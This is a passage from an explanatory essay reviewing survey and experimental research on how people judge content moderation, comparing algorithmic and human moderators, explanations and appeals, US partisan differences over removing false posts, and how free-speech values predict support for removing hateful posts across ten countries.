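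The clarity of the case better explains why Gonçalves and colleagues' result differs from Ozanne's. Participants can see for themselves that the software was right about an obviously hateful post, but they can't easily check its decision on an ambiguous one, so they fall back on what they think machines are good at. Gonçalves and colleagues had expected people to prefer human moderators for hate speech, because recognising it often takes context, but they found no such preference. However, their example needed no context, because they had tested several posts beforehand and kept one that people readily recognised as hateful. A sarcastic comment that might or might not be racist would have been a harder test.

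People also disagree about what machines are good at. Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar compared moderation by AI, by humans and by both together, using posts that contained hate speech or suicidal thoughts. According to the Penn State Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, they found that people trust an AI moderator more when they think of machines' accuracy and objectivity, and less when they think of machines' trouble with nuance. Pan and colleagues' participants expressed both views. Many called the algorithm impartial because it has no beliefs or agenda of its own, though an impartial moderator can still consistently misread jokes.

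The belief that machines are neutral is also only partly justified. Hartmann and colleagues point out that human moderators' stereotype-based biases can pass into the labels that train the software. Many people suspect that software can be biased. In Pan and colleagues' study, 16% of participants mentioned that a platform could build its own biases into an algorithm. In Pew's survey, 65% thought it very or extremely important for companies to include people with different political views when creating programs to find false information.

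Molina and Sundar also found that conservatives, and people who distrust other people, were relatively trusting of AI moderators. Pew found that Republicans were much more hostile to detection software than Democrats, but the two studies asked different questions. Pew asked whether companies' use of software to find falsehoods was good for society, and someone who opposes the whole effort will say no. Molina and Sundar asked people to judge a moderator, and someone who expects a company's staff to be biased may prefer a machine, even if they want less moderation overall.

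Most of these experiments also date from a time when moderation software mainly matched and scored posts. Large language models can consider a post's context and write out reasons for a decision, which partly answers the complaint that software can't follow nuance. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content moderation dilemmas* (2025) had 1,854 US adults and six such models choose which of two posts was more likely to violate a policy resembling X's. People and models reacted in similar ways to harder choices. That is useful to a platform deciding which cases to send to a person, but the participants judged the posts rather than the models, so the experiment can't show whether they would accept a model's decision. As models improve, people who distrust AI moderators for misreading jokes may come to accept them, but people who want a person to be answerable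 for the decision have less reason to change their minds.

### Does agreeing with the decision matter more than who made it?

In Pan and colleagues' study, perceived legitimacy depended much more on whether people agreed with a decision than on whether an expert panel or an algorithm made it. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised perceived legitimacy by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between the panel and the algorithm. In their model, people who strongly agreed with an algorithm's decision would rate the algorithm more than five points higher than similar people would rate an expert panel they strongly disagreed with. Agreement alone could account for 27% of the variation in ratings.

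This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because it sets the full range of opinion against a change of moderator. One step on the five-point agreement scale corresponded to a difference of about 1.9 points, roughly the same as replacing the algorithm with experts. One of the five legitimacy questions also asked whether participants were satisfied with how the moderator had handled the case, which is close to asking whether they agreed. But Pan and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed each question separately, so this overlap can't explain the whole effect. A more important limit is that they deliberately used divisive posts. Agreement would vary less, and so explain less, for posts that nearly everyone wants removed.

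The result holds up in two very different countries. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, on morally, emotionally and politically charged content. The moderator was an algorithm, a human, a government agency or a civil society organisation, and users either could or could not contest its decision. In both countries, whether users agreed with the decision was the most consistent influence on how legitimate they thought it was. The type of moderator and the chance to contest a decision had little direct effect, and the only benefits were marginal ones in Indonesia. With about 300 people in each country, the experiment could have missed small effects, but it found no sign that people there care more about the moderator than Americans do.

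Gonçalves and colleagues' results fit this too. The more participants agreed with the offensive post, the less fair they thought its removal was, by 0.13 points for each step on a seven-point scale, or nearly 0.8 points from one end to the other. Whether a human or an algorithm made the decision had almost no effect on how fair they thought it was.

The choice of moderator still matters. Suppose a post divides a platform's users exactly in half, and both sides feel equally strongly. Half will agree with the platform's decision and half won't, so the average rating will be about the same whether the post stays up or is removed. By Pan and colleagues' estimates, replacing an algorithm with an expert panel would raise ratings on both sides by about 1.8 points. Agreement with the decision explains more of the difference in acceptance between users than the choice of moderator does, but the platform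 can't increase agreement on a post like this.

### How often do people agree with software?

If agreement matters so much, software that makes the same decisions as users should have an advantage. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the judgments of users, a platform's AI and professional moderators on ten real comments from AOL's news site. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private information. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, asked 863 registered users whether each comment should be kept or removed, without telling them what the AI or the professionals had decided.

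Users wanted to keep the comments in 66% of their decisions. The AI had let seven of the ten comments go up immediately, and the professionals approved five. Users agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 agreed more often with the professionals, and the rest agreed equally with both.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because two judges who both keep most comments will often agree by chance. Given how many comments each side kept, chance alone would produce about 56% agreement between users and the AI and 50% between users and the professionals. The AI and the professionals also made the same decision on six of the ten comments, so the gap in their agreement with users comes entirely from the other four, and a different four could have reversed it. On three of those, the AI published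 the comment, the professionals blocked it and most users wanted to keep it. On the fourth, users were evenly split.

The AI's decision was also provisional, since a professional checked every comment it published. Users agreed with the AI more often largely because it was more lenient. In 35% of the cases where users kept a comment, they said it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. A company could get much the same agreement by telling its professionals to be more lenient, or lose it by lowering the software's threshold for holding comments back. Barnoy cautions that closer agreement with users doesn't make AI moderation more legitimate or more accurate. The study measured whether users' decisions matched the moderation decisions, and users might have reacted differently if they had learned that an AI made them.

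### Explanations

Explaining a decision makes it seem more transparent, but not necessarily fairer. Gonçalves and colleagues varied the removal notice so that it gave no reason, linked to the platform's guidelines, or named the specific problem, such as hate speech. The table shows how transparent participants thought the process was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Notice | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
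| No reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to guidelines | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

The algorithm's advantage disappeared when the notice gave any information. Perhaps people expect a human to be able to explain a decision and blame one who doesn't. Giving a specific reason did not make the outcome or the process seem fairer than giving none, but it increased trust in the human more than trust in the algorithm. If people distrusted software mainly because they couldn't see how it worked, a reason should have helped the algorithm more.

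When the moderator was an algorithm, participants thought the outcome was about 0.3 points less fair if they got a link to the guidelines than if they got no reason, and they trusted the algorithm less. The link had almost no effect on how fair a human's decision seemed. Someone who follows the link has to search a long document for the rule that a stranger's post broke, and may suspect that the software couldn't identify the rule.

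On Reddit, Zhou and colleagues found that longer and more elaborate messages from moderators were associated with more rule-breaking later, especially when the violation was serious, while a warm tone was associated with less. This doesn't show that long explanations provoke people, because moderators may write more to users who are already arguing with them, and very few users of any kind broke the rules repeatedly.

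Letting people influence the software may work better than explaining it. Molina and Sundar showed some participants a list of words that the AI used to classify posts and let them add their own. According to the Penn State Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, these participants trusted the AI as much as they trusted a human editor. A real platform could hardly let every user edit its list, since people could add a group's name to silence that group. But it could invite suggestions and show users which ones it adopted.

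### Appeals and human review

*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports that, in the experiment in Indonesia and Pakistan, perceived legitimacy was highest when users could contest an algorithm's decision and agreed with it. It dropped significantly when they could contest the decision but disagreed with it. This is nearly the reverse of what might be expected, since an appeal should matter most to people who think a decision is wrong. The offer of an appeal may remind people that software makes mistakes, which would reduce legitimacy more when they think it has just made one. A survey also can't offer participants the main benefit of an appeal, the chance of winning it.

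Even a real appeal may do little good if software handles that too. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are studied people who had tried to recover lost posts or accounts through Instagram's or TikTok's automated appeals, including activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users, and found serious gaps in how these appeals worked. People who lose an account have more at stake than a survey participant reading about a stranger's post, so their views on appeals could well be stronger. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and forbids them to rely on automation alone.

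Some scholars doubt that fairness requires a human at every stage. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023), in *Online Content Moderation*, argue that platforms can build the conditions for procedural justice into software. Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, including whether the decision-maker is neutral, gives reasons and listens to the people affected. Research on courts offers some support. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people generally thought human judges fairer than AI judges, but in some circumstances saw a hearing before an AI as no less fair. A court case gives people much more chance to be heard than a removal notice does, so a platform would have to offer much more than an automated form to get the same benefit.

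Few people seem to think of human review unprompted. Among the 28 participants in Pan and colleagues' study who trusted the algorithm most, seven added that it must be fair and impartial by design. Only three mentioned checks on its decisions, and two mentioned appeals to a human. But when Pew Research Center offered a mix of people and programs as an answer, a majority chose it.

A "mix" could describe what happened to Dana's post, which a person reviewed only after software had downgraded it. It could even describe TikTok, where software makes nearly all removals but people write the rules. Some of Pew's respondents might accept either arrangement, while others might want a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Waiting for approval would leave more false posts up for longer, but 69% of respondents said they would accept that delay for the sake of accuracy.

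## How does political ideology relate to support, and why?

In the United States, liberals and Democrats support moderation more than conservatives and Republicans do. Most of this gap seems to come from disagreement about whether platforms should remove false content at all. Disagreement about what is true explains part of it, and party loyalty explains little. Many conservatives also expect platforms to treat them unfairly, which may be one reason they oppose removal, but the evidence for this link is indirect.

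### The size of the gap

Kozyreva and colleagues found that Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to remove posts or penalise accounts on all four topics studied. Appel and colleagues found a gap of about 30 percentage points between the parties on Holocaust denial. In an October 2024 poll reported by Tech Policy Press, 28% of voters and 40% of Democrats wanted platforms always to label or moderate claims of a stolen election, rather than wait for the courts or Congress to settle the result.

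Strong liberals were also three times as likely as conservatives to say they had reported other users online (Cato Institute, 2021). Opinion on removing offensive content is divided by party, according to Benton Institute's *US public has little confidence in social media companies*. In Urman and colleagues' survey about search engines, conservatives were less supportive of five of the six measures. Most of the social media surveys recorded party rather than ideology, so they provide only indirect evidence about liberals and conservatives.

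### Do the parties disagree about what is false?

People tend to believe claims that suit their side, and few want a platform to remove something they think is true. Someone who believes that the 2020 election was stolen could favour removing all false posts and still object when a platform removes that claim. If this were the whole explanation, the parties would want the same rules and disagree only about which posts break them.

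Appel and colleagues call this the "fact gap" and tested it against two alternatives. One is "party promotion", wanting to keep a falsehood online because it helps one's own party. The other is a "preference gap", where the parties differ on whether platforms should remove false content, even when they agree that it is false and regardless of which party it helps.

In the summer of 2021, the polling firm Ipsos ran the experiment with 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a panel designed to represent the country. Each respondent saw two false headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other, with a note that fact-checkers had found them false. The 18 headlines used included claims that Joe Biden's climate plan could limit people to one burger a month and that Donald Trump had built a replica Oval Office in Florida. Respondents said whether the platform should remove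 each headline, whether they would call its removal censorship, and whether they would report it as harmful.

The note was meant to take the fact gap out of the comparison. Appel and colleagues then separated the other two explanations with this equation, in which *Y* is 1 if a respondent wants a headline removed and 0 otherwise:

*Y* = *γ*_D·*D* + *γ*_R·*R* + *β*_D·(*D* × *H*_D) + *β*_R·(*R* × *H*_R) + error

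*D* is 1 for a Democrat and *R* is 1 for a Republican. *H*_D is 1 for a headline that suits Democrats, and *H*_R is 1 for one that suits Republicans. *γ*_D is the share of Democrats who would remove a headline that suits the other party, and *β*_D is how much that share changes when the headline suits their own. *γ*_R and *β*_R are the same measures for Republicans. Party promotion would make the *β* terms negative. A preference gap would make *γ*_D larger than *γ*_R.

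The table shows the share wanting removal, first among all respondents and then among those who rated the headline inaccurate.

| Respondents | Headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Suits the other party | 75% | 34% |
| All | Suits own party | 64% | 34% |
| All | Both kinds | 69% | 34% |
| Rated it inaccurate | Suits the other party | 79% | 40% |
| Rated it inaccurate | Suits own party | 72% | 43% |
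| Rated it inaccurate | Both kinds | 76% | 42% |

Despite the note, respondents still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and they did so more often when a headline suited their party. Democrats believed 25% of the headlines that suited their party and 11% of the others, while Republicans believed 32% and 21%. These differences in belief explain little of the gap between the parties. When Appel and colleagues counted only people who agreed that a headline was false (lower half of the table), the gap was 34 points instead of 35.

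People were not randomly assigned to believe or disbelieve a headline, so the Republicans who accepted the fact-checkers' verdict may have differed from other Republicans. The two groups were similar in age, sex, income and education, but those who accepted the verdict may have trusted fact-checkers more. Appel and colleagues also looked separately at eight headlines that both parties, on average, rated inaccurate to a similar degree. On average across these headlines, about 75% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans wanted removal.

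These results show that a large gap in support remains when people agree on the facts. They don't show how much disagreement about the facts matters on a real platform, where most false posts have no note saying they are false. The headlines were also fairly trivial, and such disagreement could matter much more for claims about vaccines or election fraud.

### Does each party protect its own falsehoods?

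Many Americans dislike the opposing party intensely, and a false story can damage a politician as much as a true one. People may therefore want to keep a story online because it hurts the other party, whether or not they believe it. Appel and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that some users flag posts to advance their political aims.

The experiment provides some evidence of deliberate party promotion among Democrats, who were 11 points less likely to remove a headline when it suited their party. Republicans made no such distinction. Part of the Democrats' leniency was sincere, since they were also more likely to believe those headlines. Among Democrats who rated a headline inaccurate, the difference was 7 points. In a separate analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 62% of the original effect. After further adjustment for traits such as age and education, the remainder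 was too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats may therefore have been deliberately promoting their party, but the evidence is weaker than the 11-point difference suggests.

Party promotion can't explain why Democrats want more removed overall, because more Democrats than Republicans wanted removal even on eight of the nine headlines that suited Democrats. The gap between the parties was 30 points on those headlines and 41 on headlines that suited Republicans, because Democrats were more lenient towards their own side.

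### Do they disagree about removal itself?

The preference gap is the best supported of the three explanations. Among respondents who rated a headline inaccurate, 59% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats would call its removal censorship, excluding "don't know" answers. Republicans in the experiment made no exception for false stories about Republicans, as we would expect if they think platforms shouldn't decide what people read.

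The "preference gap" is the difference that remains after accounting for beliefs about accuracy and party advantage, so it doesn't explain why the parties differ. Appel and colleagues suggest it could arise because people with different values join different parties, or because people adopt the views of the politicians they already support. In recent years, Republican politicians have described removal as censorship, while Democratic politicians have mostly called for more moderation.

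Both parties' positions have changed before. Appel and colleagues quote a Democratic member of Congress who warned in 2003 that concentrated media ownership could lead to censorship. They also cite a 2009 study by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats were more eager than Republicans to protect free speech. This history suggests that fixed liberal and conservative values don't fully explain the gap.

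The respondents could only choose between removing a headline and leaving it up. Some Republicans who left it up might have accepted a label, and Urman and colleagues cite a national survey that found support for labelling in both parties. The 34-point gap therefore applies only to removal, and the gap for milder measures could be smaller.

### Do conservatives expect to be moderated more?

People who approve of removing falsehoods in principle may still oppose it if they expect the platform to enforce the rule mainly against their own side. Conservatives have a reason to expect this, because platforms have penalised them more often.

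*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag about the 2020 election and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. Mosleh and four colleagues also found that the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites in the month before the election.

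A neutral rule can produce unequal suspension rates when groups behave differently, so unequal rates alone are not evidence of bias. Suppose a platform suspends one in ten of the users who repeatedly share false news, regardless of their politics. If 40% of one party's users do this and 10% of the other's do, the platform will suspend 4% of the first group and 1% of the second.

The result could depend on who decides which sites are low-quality, so Mosleh and colleagues collected two sets of ratings for 60 news sites, one from eight professional fact-checkers and one from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Both sets showed roughly the same fourfold difference. This makes it hard to blame the result on left-leaning fact-checkers, although balanced groups may still mark down sites they have never heard of. Both sets of ratings also apply to whole sites, even though a low-quality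 site can publish a true story.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked instead at individual posts on X, using its Community Notes, which work much like Meta's. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of the notes users proposed were on Republicans' posts. Of the 19,569 notes the system accepted as helpful, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. The system accepts a note only if users across political lines agree on it, which should have reduced the imbalance if it came from Democrats writing hostile notes, but the imbalance grew. Republicans also did not post more on X overall, which could otherwise have explained the difference.

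Community Notes is an imperfect measure of which posts are misleading. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) cites evidence that users rate notes along party lines and that the system suppresses many helpful ones. Only about 14% of posts with a proposed note display one, so the accepted notes cover a small and possibly unrepresentative share of misleading posts. But the finding agrees with research that used other methods. For example, Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, classified Twitter users by the sources they shared and found that conservatives were more likely to see and share misinformation about Covid-19.

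None of this rules out bias by the platforms, as Mosleh acknowledges, and the Twitter users in the study don't represent conservatives or liberals in general. Platforms' choices about which falsehoods to police may also affect one side more. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* makes this point about rules on Covid-19 and vaccines. The rules did not explicitly target political content, but the communities most affected by enforcement were vaccine-sceptical ones that had begun to describe refusing a vaccine as a civil right, a message that fitted conservative politics. The researchers quoted there add that their studies took platforms' stated policies as given, so they could not tell whether the companies had departed from those policies in a biased way.

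Conservatives' attitudes toward moderation depend more on what they believe about it than on whether those beliefs are correct. In the Cato Institute's survey, 81% of Republicans thought that Facebook and Twitter had violated the First Amendment by banning Trump, although the amendment restricts government rather than private companies. But three-quarters of all Americans in that survey did not trust social media companies to moderate fairly. Such widespread distrust cannot explain the party gap on its own, so something more specific must also contribute, such as a belief that moderation targets one's own side.

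Appel and colleagues found that 34% of Republicans wanted falsehoods removed, whether the falsehoods helped Republicans or Democrats. If Republicans opposed removal only to protect Republican posts, more of them would have supported removing falsehoods that helped Democrats. A belief that social media companies are biased could still explain their opposition, because they may not want a biased company to have the power to remove posts at all. Appel and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it, because they asked only half the respondents about trust in social media companies.

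Personal experience with moderation explains little of the partisan gap in support for removing headlines. In the study by Appel and colleagues, about 19% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said a platform had removed one of their posts, and people with this experience were 15 points less likely to want a headline removed. Multiplying the 10-point difference in experience by the 15-point effect accounts for only about 1.5 points of the gap. The gap also didn't shrink when the researchers adjusted for experience and other traits. Conservatives can still expect unfair treatment without having lost a post themselves, because they know what happened to Trump.

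### Distrust of people in power

Some opposition to moderation comes from a distrust of authority that exists on both the left and the right. In the summer of 2021, Gallup asked 10,226 US adults whether government, social media companies or individual users should be responsible for what appears on social media. The survey also measured anti-establishment beliefs, using the statements that a few people will always run things despite elections and that official government explanations can't be trusted.

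People who agreed more strongly with these statements were less supportive of moderation by companies and more inclined to leave responsibility with users. They were also less likely to favour government regulation. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 10% lower odds of favouring it, so the odds were roughly 36% lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. These associations remained after adjusting for ideology, age, sex, race, education and internet use.

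Among people with weak anti-establishment beliefs, liberals tended to support government regulation and conservatives did not. Among those with the strongest anti-establishment beliefs, neither group was likely to support it. For moderation by companies, the association between anti-establishment beliefs and support did not clearly differ between liberals and conservatives. A left-wing user who sees Meta as a powerful corporation and a right-wing user who sees it as a liberal institution may therefore both oppose its moderation because they distrust the establishment.

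Anti-establishment beliefs complicate the left–right account but don't replace it, since they explained only an extra 2.6% of the variation in support for moderation by companies and an extra 3% for individual responsibility. The questions also made people choose between authorities, so they measured who people thought should be in charge more than how much content they thought should come down. Someone who prefers user responsibility to company moderation could still want platforms to remove death threats.

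### A survey that found no link with party

Urman and colleagues mention one US survey, by Riedl, Whipple and Wallace, that found no relationship between party and support for moderation among about a thousand internet users. Hendrix (2021), in *Concerns about censorship key driver of US opinions on social media regulation*, lists some of the statements from the survey. One expressed support for platforms that forbid users to post "certain kinds of content", and others proposed that platforms review all content before or after publication.

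The survey's vague wording may partly explain why its results differ from those of other surveys. A Republican thinking of pornography and a Democrat thinking of vaccine rumours could both agree that platforms should prohibit "certain kinds of content". The survey also dates from 2020 or earlier, before platforms banned Trump.

A more important reason may be that the analysis included people's attitudes to censorship, which was the strongest predictor. Suppose 80% of people who aren't worried about censorship support moderation, compared with 30% of those who are, and party makes no further difference. If 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans are worried, then 65% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans will support moderation. A regression that adjusts for worry about censorship will show no effect of party, even though the parties are 20 points apart.

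Riedl and colleagues' null result is therefore compatible with Appel and colleagues' finding. We would expect both if the main reason Republicans support moderation less is that more of them see it as censorship. The null result is good evidence that party has little influence beyond such attitudes, but it doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans want the same thing.

### Has the gap changed?

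In Pew's surveys, the partisan gap in support for restricting false information online has changed a great deal. In 2018, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to want technology companies to restrict it. The difference grew to 33 points in 2023 and then shrank to 26 in early 2025. The gap on government restrictions went from 3 points to 31 and then 15.

Republican support for action by companies barely changed, so nearly all of the change came from Democrats. Most of the increase among Democrats came by the summer of 2021, after the first year of the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The question doesn't specify what the false information is, so some Democrats may have begun to associate it with Republican claims about vaccines and the election. Appel and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people specific headlines.

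Fixed differences in values do not easily explain a gap that nearly triples in five years. Better explanations are changes in politicians' messages and events that gave Democrats new reasons to worry about falsehoods. Some people may also have changed party, which would alter the gap even if nobody changed their mind about moderation.

The figures also count against the idea that fear of biased platforms is the main thing holding down Republican support. When Pew Research Center (2025) ran its latest survey, Musk already owned Twitter, Trump was back in office, and Meta had announced the end of its US fact-checking, which many conservatives had wanted. If Republicans had opposed restrictions mainly because they expected hostile companies to apply them, their support should have risen by then. They may not yet have noticed the changes, or may not have expected them to last, or louder warnings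 about censorship may have cancelled out any gain in trust.

When the president changed, support for government restrictions rose slightly among Republicans and fell among Democrats. No poll from 2026 appears to repeat Pew's question by party. But Democrats' greater worry about government control of news in Napolitan's April survey suggests that conservatives are not the only people concerned about censorship. Many Democrats who distrust the Trump administration may still want platforms to remove falsehoods.

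## How much do views on free speech matter, and do they work alike across countries?

In all ten countries that one team compared, people who put free speech ahead of preventing harm are less willing to have hateful posts removed. The link is strong in the United States and Sweden and fairly weak in Slovakia. Part of the link comes from how researchers measure this preference, because asking people to weigh free speech against harm is similar to asking them what to do about a harmful post.

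### One hateful post in ten countries

Theocharis, Kosmidis, Zilinsky and Quint (2026) report the comparison in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*. Between 24 October and 26 November 2024, they surveyed 13,475 people, about 1,300 in each country, using quotas for age, gender and education. Everyone read the same post, which said that certain people "should be punished" and called them "filthy animals". The researchers adapted it from Twitter's own example of a post that broke its rules.

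Above the post, each respondent read one of three randomly assigned explanations, which said that the post attacked someone for having a different ethnicity or skin colour, gender, or sexual orientation from the attacker. Respondents then chose whether the platform should do nothing, label the post, downgrade it, remove it or suspend the account.

Across all countries, 72% chose hard moderation (removal or suspension), about 21% chose a label or downgrading, and 7% would have done nothing. Support for hard moderation was 74% when the post attacked someone's ethnicity, 72% for sexual orientation and 69% for gender. The gaps were larger within some countries. In the United States, 48% wanted hard moderation for attacks on gender, compared with 60% for each of the other two. Support in Sweden was also lower for gender than for sexual orientation (60% compared with 72%), while in South Africa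 it was higher (84% compared with 76%).

Theocharis and colleagues conclude that the extremity of the language matters more than who is attacked. Their experiment tests this only in a limited way, because it varied the kind of trait, such as gender or ethnicity, and never named a group. A person with "a different gender" from the attacker could be a woman or a man, and a Brazilian and a Swede may picture different victims when they read about ethnicity. The earlier experiments that found large differences between targets compared specific groups, such as LGBTQ people and billionaires.

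### Ideology and values

Before seeing the post, respondents placed themselves on two scales from 0 to 100. One ran from left to right (liberal to conservative in the United States). The other measured how important they considered free speech "relative to the harm it might cause", from 0 (strong preference for free speech) to 100 (strong preference for protection from harm).

The last two columns of the table show the change in support for hard moderation, in percentage points, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of each scale. On the first scale, this compares someone further left than about 90% of their country's respondents with someone further right than about 90%.

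| Country | Want hard moderation | Want no action | Change from left to right | Change from free speech to harm prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 82% | 4% | −14 | +16 |
| Brazil | 81% | 4% | −18 | +26 |
| South Africa | 80% | 4% | −2 | +18 |
| Germany | 73% | 6% | −20 | +22 |
| Australia | 71% | 8% | −16 | +27 |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 8% | −24 | +25 |
| Slovakia | 69% | 7% | +4 | +11 |
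| Sweden | 66% | 10% | −14 | +30 |
| Greece | 66% | 7% | −10 | +18 |
| United States | 56% | 14% | −16 | +30 |

Each change has a margin of error of five to eight points, so the ideology figures for South Africa and Slovakia are indistinguishable from zero. In the other eight countries, people on the right were clearly less supportive. The paper's text gives a range of 14 to 24 points for these countries, but that range leaves out Greece.

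Support for moderation falls steadily from left to right in France, Germany and Greece. In Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, it stays high from the left to the centre, then drops sharply on the right. The left–right gap can also depend on what the post attacks. The French right wanted less moderation than the left mainly when the post attacked someone's ethnicity, and Sweden had no left–right gap when it attacked someone's sexual orientation. With about 450 people per version in each country, some of these patterns may be due to chance.

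The American gap of 16 points is not unusual internationally, although moderation is an especially bitter political issue in the United States. It is also about half the 35-point gap that Appel and colleagues found between Democrats and Republicans on removing false headlines, even though it compares people near the two ends of the ideology scale, who should differ more than the average Democrat and Republican. Americans may be less divided over dehumanising abuse than over falsehoods, as Urman and colleagues' results for search engines also suggest.

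Views on free speech predicted support for algorithmic moderation in every country, including the two where ideology did not. Theocharis and colleagues describe this effect as much stronger than that of ideology. That is true in Sweden, the United States and South Africa, but in France, Germany and the United Kingdom the two effects are within a couple of points of each other.

The researchers also examined the two predictors together. In simplified form, their model is:

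Support for hard moderation = *a* + *b*₁*I* + *b*₂*V* + *b*₃(*I* × *V*)

*I* is a person's position from left to right, and *V* is their position from free speech to harm prevention. Moving one point to the right changes support by *b*₁ + *b*₃*V*, so the effect of ideology can depend on a person's values. Ideology made the most difference among people who strongly favoured free speech. Those who put harm prevention first wanted the post removed or the account suspended whether they were on the left or the right. Left-wing defenders of free speech were more likely than others on the left to want no action.

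### Do values explain the differences between countries?

The researchers chose the countries partly for their legal traditions. American and Swedish law gives unusual weight to the speaker's liberty, while the law in France, Germany, Brazil and South Africa gives more weight to the dignity of the person attacked. German law, for instance, bans Holocaust denial and can punish personal insults.

Support for hard moderation follows this division quite closely. The four "dignity" countries have the four highest figures in the table, and the United States and Sweden are among the three lowest. Theocharis and colleagues nonetheless stress that values cut across national traditions, and write that attitudes depend less on context than people often assume. Kosmidis, however, said in the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* that beliefs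 are "strongly dependent on cultural norms, political experiences and legal traditions".

Both statements are defensible. Within each country, people who care more about harm are more supportive of removal. But average support differs between countries by as much as 26 points, and values account for only part of that difference.

*What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) reports country averages on a values scale that weighs free speech against harm, with lower scores favouring free speech. The averages were 37.4 in Sweden, 41.8 in Greece, 42.4 in the United States and 56.3 in South Africa. Greeks and Americans had almost identical averages, yet Greeks were 10 points more likely to want hard moderation. Swedes were also 10 points more likely than Americans to want it, even though they lean further towards free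 speech.

A rough calculation supports this. If the 10th and 90th percentiles of American opinion are 70 points apart on the values scale, moving the average American 14 points to the South African average would raise support by about 6 points (14 ÷ 70 × 30). The actual gap in support between the two countries is 24 points.

Something else must make Americans more reluctant. It could be the law, since people may learn from it what to expect from a platform as well as what to value. It could also be trust in companies, recent politics or the habits of people who join survey panels in each country. Ten countries are too few, and differ in too many ways, to tell these explanations apart. The fieldwork also spanned the US presidential election of 5 November 2024, when Americans were hearing a good deal about censorship.

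Attitudes to free speech can also shift within a few years. In October 2024, The Future of Free Speech (2025), an organisation that promotes free expression, had YouGov and its partners survey people in 33 countries. The United States had one of the three largest falls in support since 2021, while Sweden, Norway and Denmark were among the five most supportive countries. In most countries, people backed free speech in the abstract but were less willing to allow statements that offend minorities. The survey mostly asked what governments should permit, so a Swede who strongly supported free speech in it could still want Facebook to remove a statement that offends minorities.

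### Is the values question too close to the answer?

Saying that preventing harm matters more than free speech is close to saying that platforms should remove harmful posts. A measure this similar to the outcome will usually predict it better than a broader one such as ideology, which also covers taxes, immigration and many other issues. The larger effect of values is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that values lie "deeper" than politics.

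The two questions differ, however. If they were identical, the effect should be large everywhere, but it was only 11 points in Slovakia. The researchers also put unrelated questions between the two, which makes it less likely that people were trying to answer consistently. A person can also value free speech highly and still think it doesn't cover a call to punish "filthy animals".

In most countries, support for hard moderation stopped rising past the middle of the values scale. People who were only slightly more concerned about harm than free speech supported it about as much as those most concerned about harm. The scale therefore mainly separates committed defenders of free speech from everyone else.

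Better evidence would link the value to something people do. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al., 2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported potentially illegal content to REspect!, a German organisation that forwards criminal posts to the police, and compared them with the 1,353 German adults in the ten-country survey. The reporters put more emphasis on protection from harm, so the value is associated with a willingness to act. But they were also older, better educated, more politically active and much further left, and any of these traits might explain why they reported posts. Only about 5% to 11% of the people invited each month took the survey, and those with the strongest views may have been the most likely to respond.

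The result matters for platforms that rely more on user reports, as Meta has since 2025. If people who report to platforms resemble those who use REspect!, their reports will reflect stricter standards than the public's. But the two groups may differ, since 34% of Germans have reported content to a platform and only about 5% have used an outside organisation, according to figures cited by Quint et al.

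### Threats, insults and falsehoods

A platform following its own rules would remove the post in the experiment, so the 72% is a poor guide to ordinary moderation. That figure is closer to the reaction to threats in Pradel and colleagues' American experiments than to the reaction to insults, which most participants would have left alone. Values might matter more for milder posts, because there is more room for disagreement than when 82% agree, or they might matter less if people see an insult as too trivial to raise the question of harm.

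*Content Warning*, an earlier report by the same team, covers other kinds of content. It uses the same 2024 survey, so it adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the experiment. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 79% of respondents thought platforms should remove incitement to violence, from 63% in the United States to 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia. For threats, 14% wanted them to stay up so that users could respond. And 17% thought people should be free to post offensive content to criticise particular groups, from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

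People were much less willing to restrict news that the government considers false than to restrict threats. heise online, a German technology news site, reports that 44% would allow users to share such news, ranging from 31% in the United Kingdom to 59% in Greece. The overall figure is about three times the share who would leave threats up. People can usually recognise a threat themselves, but many may fear how a government would use the power to declare news false.

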